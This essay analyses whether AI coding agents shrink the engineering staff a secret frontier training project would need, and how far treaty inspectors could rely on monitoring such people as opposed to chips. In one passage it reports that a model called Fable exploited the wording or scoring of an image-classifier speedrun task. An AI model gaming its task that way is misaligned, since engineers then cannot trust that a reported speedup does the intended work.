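By September 2026, models could write correct single-GPU kernels most of the time. Agarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 56 KernelBench tasks. It produced correct kernels for 91 percent of the tasks and real speedups for 22 tasks, with a median of 1.235 times. Their baseline was harder to beat than METR's because they compared each kernel with the fastest of several standard versions, including one produced by PyTorch's automatic compiler.

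But the effect on a whole program depends on how much of its time the kernel takes up. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the program saves

s × (1 − 1/σ)

of its time. A speedup of 1.235 for an operation that takes 3 percent of the time saves only 0.6 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues found that A100 GPUs training a language model with 14 billion parameters spent 64 percent of their time on matrix multiplication and attention kernels that specialists had already optimised. The optimiser took another 18 percent and was already close to the limit set by memory speed. Operations that an AI-written kernel might plausibly improve took 16 percent. If GPT-5.6 sped up 39 percent of that portion by a factor of 1.235, as it did on the benchmark, a training step would become about 1.2 percent shorter.

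Recommendation models had more to gain, because such operations took 42 percent of training time and 58 percent of the time spent running the finished model. GPT-5.6 made one of these operations almost seven times as fast by combining eight table lookups into a single kernel. AI-written kernels therefore save the most time on operations that specialists have optimized least.

The study assumes that nobody can improve the specialists' kernels, and it covers a single GPU. Its comparison leaves out 8-bit matrix multiplication and the hiding of data transfers between GPUs, which gave DeepSeek's engineers most of their savings. An AI system that could write only ordinary single-GPU kernels would be a poor substitute for those engineers.

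Databricks has used AI agents to generate specialised kernels for its own products. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes the agent system, which the company says validates the kernels rigorously. This is little evidence about training, because the company is describing its own product and the kernels are for running finished models.

### Code for several GPUs

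*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work much closer to DeepSeek's. Of its 101 tasks in communication between GPUs, nine involve expert parallelism and eight come from DeepEP. Other tasks combine transfers and computation in one kernel. A model receives a description and a source file with parts missing. The test program runs the completed code on real clusters with NVIDIA or AMD chips and checks that the model left the rest of the file unchanged.

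OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 57 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. For 31 percent of the tasks, its code was also at least 95 percent as fast as the expert's version.

Ma and colleagues gave two cheaper models a budget of about $1.91 per task and let them revise their code over several rounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 percent of the tasks, and 45.5 percent at near-expert speed or better. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61 percent, and its correct solutions were on average 12.5 percent faster than the experts' code. In early rounds the models mostly fixed code that crashed or would not compile, and in later rounds they made it faster.

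Open-weight models may matter more than these closed ones for a secret project, because the project could run a downloaded model without the developer knowing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20 percent of the tasks at first, at a cost of two cents each, and 42 percent after five rounds. It solved eight more tasks in the fifth round, so it might have solved more with further attempts.

Extra rounds helped much less with specialised libraries. V4-Pro solved almost no tasks that used ThunderKittens, even after five rounds, because it could not call the library's functions correctly. GPT-5.5 solved 54 percent of those tasks on its first attempt. In Hume's experience, too, models did best on problems that many engineers had written about. A project could make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model the library's documentation, as METR did for two GPU languages in 2025.

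The programming language also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter open model to write kernels, nearly 11 percent of those in Triton were correct on the first attempt, compared with none in CUDA. Most of the CUDA failures came from the code that connects a kernel to the main program, and the model rarely got as far as the GPU's work. Languages such as Triton and TileLang therefore help AI systems for some of the same reasons they help people.

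CommBench tests only part of the job, because experts had already divided each problem into functions and decided what each should do. The models may also have seen the original code in training, since DeepEP and several of the other libraries are public. Adapting that code to an unfamiliar network would be a harder test, and more relevant to a secret project with unusual hardware.

### Building a whole training system

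Google DeepMind's Feinberg, who reported strong demand for kernel engineers, said in May 2026 that models could not yet do this work. Four months earlier, Hume had described a model matching the best applicant on his test. The two statements are compatible, because Hume's test was a self-contained problem with a score, while Feinberg's team has to keep real training runs going. Hume also wrote that Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty of work debugging difficult faults, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to verify results and simplifying code that Claude had written.

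Later results narrow the gap further but do not close it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR's staff also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and judged none of the designs useful. Designing a training system involves both kinds of task. An engineer can time a transfer kernel immediately, but may not learn for weeks whether a pipeline schedule suits the next model or whether a number format will stay stable in a long run.

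AI systems can already improve small training programs as a whole. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. This pilot compared only the two models, so it does not measure how much slower the participants would have been without AI.

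In another test, models had to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75. Fable set the record, partly by changing how the program launched its kernels and combining steps of the optimiser. As the title indicates, Fable also exploited the wording or scoring of its task, so an engineer would have to check whether a faster program still did the intended task.

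These programs are tiny compared with V3's. Researchers could run each image-training solution 200 times to get a reliable score, whereas a laboratory can afford only one full run of a frontier model. Feinberg's statement is out of date for many individual kernels and for small programs, though none of these results contradicts it for a system on thousands of GPUs. But CommBench did not include Fable 5 or later models, so its scores probably understate what the best systems could do by the end of the year.

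AI may already help with such systems in a more limited way. The Allen Institute's team gave up on its own version of MegaMoE mainly because it lacked the labour, which is what coding agents supply most cheaply.

### Fewer specialists, or more output from each

When coding takes less time, a company can employ fewer specialists or have the same number do more. Anthropic seems to have chosen more output. Hume wrote that the company still needed more strong performance engineers, even though its model had matched the best applicants. Writing kernels faster also allows more experiments, which need more kernels.

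A treaty violator has less reason to expand in this way. If it wanted to reproduce a published design such as V3, the engineering work would be roughly fixed, and it would need fewer people with each task that an AI system took over. A secret project could therefore need very few engineers even while demand for them at frontier laboratories is high.

A small laboratory would still need some systems engineers even if AI took over all the coding. Suppose five engineers spend 60 percent of their time writing and tuning code and 40 percent finding faults and checking results. Without the coding, the remaining work would occupy two people, or fewer if AI also helped with the debugging. They would have to notice when a fast kernel gave wrong results or when hardware was faulty despite a falling loss, and losing one of them would hurt the project more than losing one of the original five.

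## Whom a people-based regime would have to watch

If AI systems did most of the coding, a secret project might need only two or three infrastructure engineers. The fifth premise of the treaty argument is that inspectors could identify such people and observe what they do. No agreement yet provides for such monitoring of AI staff, so the evidence comes from written proposals, simple probability calculations and earlier weapons agreements.

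### Three proposals

Some of the people-based methods that Baker and colleagues describe can work even if nobody chooses to disclose a violation. Staff can reveal one by accident in an interview, perhaps by giving conflicting accounts, and intelligence agencies can operate without the other state's cooperation.

A potential whistleblower needs a way to talk without being overheard. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length would not give a whistleblower away. Employees could read the parts of their company's declaration that concern their own work and tell the inspectors whether they are true. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand to protect trade secrets.

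Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. If a company lied about a declared training run, the researchers and engineers who worked on it could notice. If the company secretly used a declared cluster for something else, the staff who manage the cluster might notice. A hidden cluster would involve many more people, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and the people who designed and set it up. Engineers appear on the list for every kind of violation. Baker and colleagues add that anyone trying to deceive monitoring equipment through software might need experts in low-level implementation.

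In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect much less from such methods. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes useful when little is at stake but severely limited when a state's security is involved. The state chooses who works on a secret project and can influence who talks to inspectors. Proving its innocence is also difficult, because it can show what a particular team has been doing but can hardly show that no other team exists. They therefore assume that whistleblower programmes work in settings such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

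The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues also doubt that people-based checks would catch a small, loyal team, but they include them because the checks need no new technology and could start on short notice.

### Does "researcher" include an engineer?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone further and written a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would have exceeded that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make the permitted amount of computing more dangerous.

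Article IX of the draft would let the United States and China interview "researchers" who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whether these measures would cover the people who wrote DeepEP or DualPipe depends on what counts as restricted research.

An earlier version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would fairly clearly have covered DualPipe's designers. Its *Article II* lists "parallelism strategies" among the methods used to create frontier models, along with architectures, optimisers and data. *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to those methods that raises capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". DualPipe is a parallelism strategy that makes development more efficient, so designing it would have been restricted research.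 *Article IX* would then have allowed inspectors to monitor its designers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment.

The November 2025 version is narrower and no longer mentions whereabouts. Its definitions still include parallelism strategies, but Article VIII no longer uses the defined phrase. The article now restricts better training methods that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required".

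DeepSeek's two main techniques together made V3's training roughly 1.6 to 3.3 times as fast. A threefold saving might count as dramatic, but 17 percent, the low estimate for 8-bit arithmetic alone, hardly would. "Computational resources" is also ambiguous. DualPipe saves a lot of chips or chip-hours, but it saves no operations, the unit of the draft's training limits, because the GPUs perform the same operations in less time.

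Article VIII also covers research that would undermine verification, which might be the better fit. Faster training lets a smaller cluster finish the same run, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues already allow for good engineering in their limit on chips. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations if they ran at 50 percent of their 8-bit peak. V3's training reached about 17 percent of that peak, and at that rate the same 16 chips would need nearly six years. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, since 16 chips spend less time exchanging data than 2,048 do.

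The commentary on Article IX suggests that the drafters used "researcher" loosely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have a technical staff of about 5,000 "researchers". They counted 2,708 contributors to six models, ranging from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. DeepSeek-V3 accounts for 199 of these contributors, and its list mixes scientists with engineers. However, the only engineers the commentary discusses separately are those who design and manufacture chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring the companies might be cheaper than monitoring these individuals.

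Contributor lists also omit some infrastructure engineers. Baker and colleagues point out that OpenAI thanks Microsoft Azure in its GPT-4 paper for designing and managing infrastructure, apparently without naming Azure's staff as contributors.

On the most natural reading, Article IX covers an engineer who invents a pipeline schedule but not one who installs published code on a new cluster and keeps it running, because that work is not research. Yet a violator copying V3 would mainly need the second kind of engineer. The drafters could close this gap by extending the article to people who have designed, built or operated large training systems.

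Other parts of the draft cover such people. Article X protects whistleblowers who are employees, contractors or suppliers, whatever their job. The notes on Article V suggest that governments looking for chips could interview technicians who know how to build data centres. The only uncertainty is therefore whom inspectors may question and track under the research ban.

### What an engineer could tell an interviewer

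A research scientist on V3 would have known the number of active parameters and training tokens, which is enough to work out the total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An infrastructure engineer could have reached the same total from the machines. V3's pre-training used 2,048 GPUs for about 54 days, at an average of 343 trillion operations per second each:

2,048 × 343 trillion × 54 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

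Either person could therefore have told an inspector that the run was more than three times the draft's limit. Questioning both would be more useful, because the inspector could compare their answers. If the engineer's figures implied twice as many operations as the scientist's, the scientist's account would be missing part of the cluster's work. Failed runs or smaller experiments could innocently explain the gap, but the inspector would know to ask about it.

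A laboratory can't easily hide some facts about its cluster and training runs from its systems engineers. Whoever divided V3's work among the GPUs had to know the size of the cluster. Engineers who tune data transfers have to know how many GPUs share a fast connection, what kind of network links the servers and whether all the servers are at one site. They also see how long a run lasts and how often it restarts. A scientist can submit a job without knowing most of this, although in a small laboratory many scientists would learn it anyway.

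Engineers know less about the purpose of a run, because the same kernels and schedule could train a permitted medical model or a forbidden general one. Someone who chose the data would be much better able to say which it was. Engineers are therefore most useful as witnesses when an agreement limits the size of clusters or training runs, and scientists when it restricts what a model may learn to do.

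### Three rosters

The table shows three sizes for the list of people a regime could watch. The 5,000 figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate of the technical staff at top AI companies. The other two sizes are assumptions, and so is the false-alarm rate of 2 percent a year, which is the share of people on a list who make an innocent job change that looks suspicious.

| Who is on the roster | Size | What it could reveal | What it would miss | False alarms a year |
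|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists at declared laboratories | 3,000 | New architectures, data and training methods | Most details of clusters, and projects that copy a published model | 60 |
| Scientists and infrastructure engineers at declared laboratories | 5,000 | Also cluster size, network, run length and undeclared use of a known cluster | Skilled people at other companies, and staff whom a state does not declare | 100 |
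| Everyone who appears to have the skill, including at chip makers, cloud companies and open-source projects | 20,000 | Also unexplained departures from those companies and projects | People who learn the skill inside a secret project | 400 |

The third list is longer than any likely number of fully qualified engineers because inspectors could not test everyone and would have to include many people who only might have the skill. It could easily be longer still. Scher and colleagues mention about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences and about a million employees at the main hardware companies.

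Moving from the first list to the second takes little extra effort because it adds 2,000 people at companies where inspectors would already be working. These people also know what inspectors most want to check about a cluster. The third list is four times as long as the second and brings in companies that train no frontier models, along with volunteers who maintain free software.

A list of these engineers would also be harder to compile. Open-source maintainers are fairly easy to find, since public code repositories record who wrote what, but engineers at closed companies may publish nothing. Even public code doesn't always identify its contributors, as with the Tencent engineers who sped up DeepEP.

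At a declared laboratory, inspectors can at least check the staff list they are given. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at publications and social media, testing whether people know what their jobs would require, and comparing the number of staff with what is normal for the work. If a state sent impostors or left people out, those who did attend could tell the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues also asked specialists about a neighbouring field, hardware security. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, but only a handful of groups that are very good at finding ways to attack hardware, and those groups know one another. Another academic estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. Inspectors might meet most people in a field of that size. Infrastructure engineering is probably larger, and its engineers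 work for many more kinds of employer.

### The chance of watching the right people

Suppose a secret project needs n infrastructure engineers, and inspectors watch a fraction w of everyone who could do the work. If the project picked its engineers at random, the chance that inspectors were watching none of them would be

(1 − w)ⁿ

| Engineers needed | Chance that none is watched, w = 5% | Chance that none is watched, w = 20% |
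|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |

Watching 5 percent of a pool of 20,000 people means watching 1,000, and watching 20 percent means watching 4,000. The larger effort makes inspectors much more likely to be watching at least one engineer on a project of ten, but on a project of two they would still most likely be watching neither. Automation that reduces the number of engineers a project needs therefore weakens this kind of monitoring, even if it never replaces all of them.

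Inspectors may watch an engineer and still learn nothing. If they watch a share w of the pool, and each watched engineer on the project has a probability d of giving them a useful sign, the chance of learning nothing about a project with n engineers is (1 − wd)ⁿ. For ten engineers, watching 20 percent of the pool with a 25 percent chance of a sign from each watched engineer leaves a 60 percent chance of learning nothing. The chance would be the same if inspectors watched only 5 percent of the pool but every watched engineer on the project gave a useful sign.

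The formula also treats each engineer as a separate random draw. This overstates the inspectors' chance of watching at least one of them, because projects hire people who know and trust one another, often from the same team. If all ten came from one team that inspectors watched either completely or not at all, the chance of missing everybody at w = 20 percent would be 80 percent instead of 11 percent.

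The employer matters for the same reason. Inspectors who watched all 5,000 people on the second roster would cover a quarter of the third, and the formula would give a 6 percent chance of missing all ten engineers on a project. But if those ten had worked for chip makers and cloud companies, the inspectors would miss all of them. The state behind the project can also influence who joins it, so the engineers are unlikely to be a random sample.

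Connections between people can help inspectors too. At the assumed rate, a team of 50 would produce one suspicious job change a year, so ten at once would stand out. Colleagues who stayed would probably also notice, and any of them could report it.

The longest roster would produce 400 false alarms a year, and nearly all of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Even if all ten of the project's engineers set off an alarm, only one alarm in 41 would be real. On the second roster it would be one in 11, provided that all ten were on it. If each alarm took two inspectors a week to investigate, 400 would keep about 17 inspectors busy all year, which a treaty organisation could afford.

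### Engineers after the Cold War

The closest precedent for tracking technical staff relied on paying them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments feared that its weapons specialists would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, funded civilian projects to keep the specialists employed and in contact with foreign colleagues. Its founding agreement covered weapons engineers as well as scientists. The United States also passed a law in 1992 offering up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

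Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for monitoring employment. An organisation that pays people for a project learns where they work and what they are working on, and the pay gives staff a reason to come forward. The method could suit a treaty that halted frontier training, since many AI staff would then lose their jobs. Supporting 5,000 people at $500,000 a year, near the bottom of current pay for senior staff at frontier laboratories, would cost $2.5 billion annually. People with no other job in the field might accept much less.

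Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for the interviews. Under a 1997 model agreement, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may look for undeclared nuclear material and interview operators. Scher and colleagues compare this with their proposed interviews of researchers. But operators run facilities, so the comparison better supports interviewing infrastructure engineers than researchers.

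An international inspectorate also has limits. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. Interviews can worry a state for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would learn about the organisations protecting his regime. An engineer who can describe a cluster's network may likewise know where a military keeps its chips.

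### Ordinary workers and powerful governments

Most people on any of these lists would never break the treaty, yet they would have to explain career changes to inspectors and perhaps attend interviews for years. Some would be volunteers who once improved an open-source library. People might stop contributing to open-source projects, or avoid the field altogether, to stay off the lists.

Some of this burden is avoidable. Whistleblower programmes can be open to everyone without tracking people. Interviews can be short and limited to agreed questions. Under the draft, a researcher's home state could also send an observer to watch for misconduct. But an observer would make it harder for the researcher to speak freely, which is why Baker and colleagues prefer private conversations.

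A government could use the same list to control the people on it. China already restricts AI specialists' travel without any treaty. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes limits since early 2026 on foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even a short trip abroad. According to Bloomberg's sources, Beijing plans to add more people over time. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports a separate measure, introduced on 15 September 2026, that bans people from leaving China if the government considers them a danger to industrial or technological security.

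These measures are meant to keep technology and talent in the country. They suggest that a determined government can identify its own key AI staff, which supports part of the fifth premise. But foreign inspectors need the same knowledge, and the government may not share it. Engineers are also less likely to speak openly to a foreign interviewer if they and their families need permission to travel.

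Democracies have also restricted technical staff. Harack and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project controlled where its personnel lived, where they travelled and whom they met. They expect extreme limits on personal liberty to be politically difficult in liberal countries today. They also discuss continuous AI monitoring of key staff, and warn that the collected data would be an extremely valuable target for spies.

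Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers. They reply mainly that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because superintelligence could give one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose safeguards such as multilateral control and a narrow legal scope. The comparison of risks may be a good argument for an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement should include tracking people. Tracking would be justified only if it added enough to chip monitoring to outweigh the extra risk of abuse.

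### Chips instead of people

Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to account for everyone who could know a particular fact, but comparatively easy to account for all cutting-edge AI hardware. Few factories can make the chips, and large clusters need buildings and a lot of power. Baker and colleagues rate AI chips as relatively specialised with a large physical footprint, and skilled people as somewhat specialised with a medium footprint. Monitoring something specialised intrudes less on unrelated activities. Unlike chips, people also have privacy that monitoring can invade and families that can be threatened.

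This is a strong case for starting with chips, but smaller numbers of hidden chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. V3's 2,048 GPUs are close to the 1,000-chip case they are unsure about. At V3's speed, a cluster of that size would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days.

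Engineering affects where a project falls in that range. Without overlap and 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek would have needed 3,200 to 6,800 GPUs to train V3 in the same two months, and the upper figure is much closer to the 10,000 that inspectors could probably find. So infrastructure engineers matter most for projects small enough that inspectors might not find the chips.

Chip monitoring also takes time to set up. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a broader, more robust system would take one to three years. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that governments could quickly add to existing data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than any of these systems.

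Monitoring people and monitoring chips can also support each other. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a violator with a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading a second, independent check has a 1 percent chance of evading both. By this reasoning, even a weak check on people would help. If a check on chips missed 20 percent of secret projects, adding a check on people that missed 60 percent would lower the chance of evading both to 12 percent. The checks would not be fully independent, since the same state could try to defeat both. But interfering with the monitoring of chips would also take people, who might reveal it.

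Inspectors would need their own infrastructure engineers. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could estimate a cluster's work from its electricity use. The estimate depends on utilisation, and if inspectors assume too low a figure, they miss some of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help honest operators reach it. The inspectors' engineers would have to know that figure for each new chip and model, and be able to improve another organisation's training code.

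Such people would be expensive. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses expertise because its staff can serve at most seven years. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods as well as replacing its staff.
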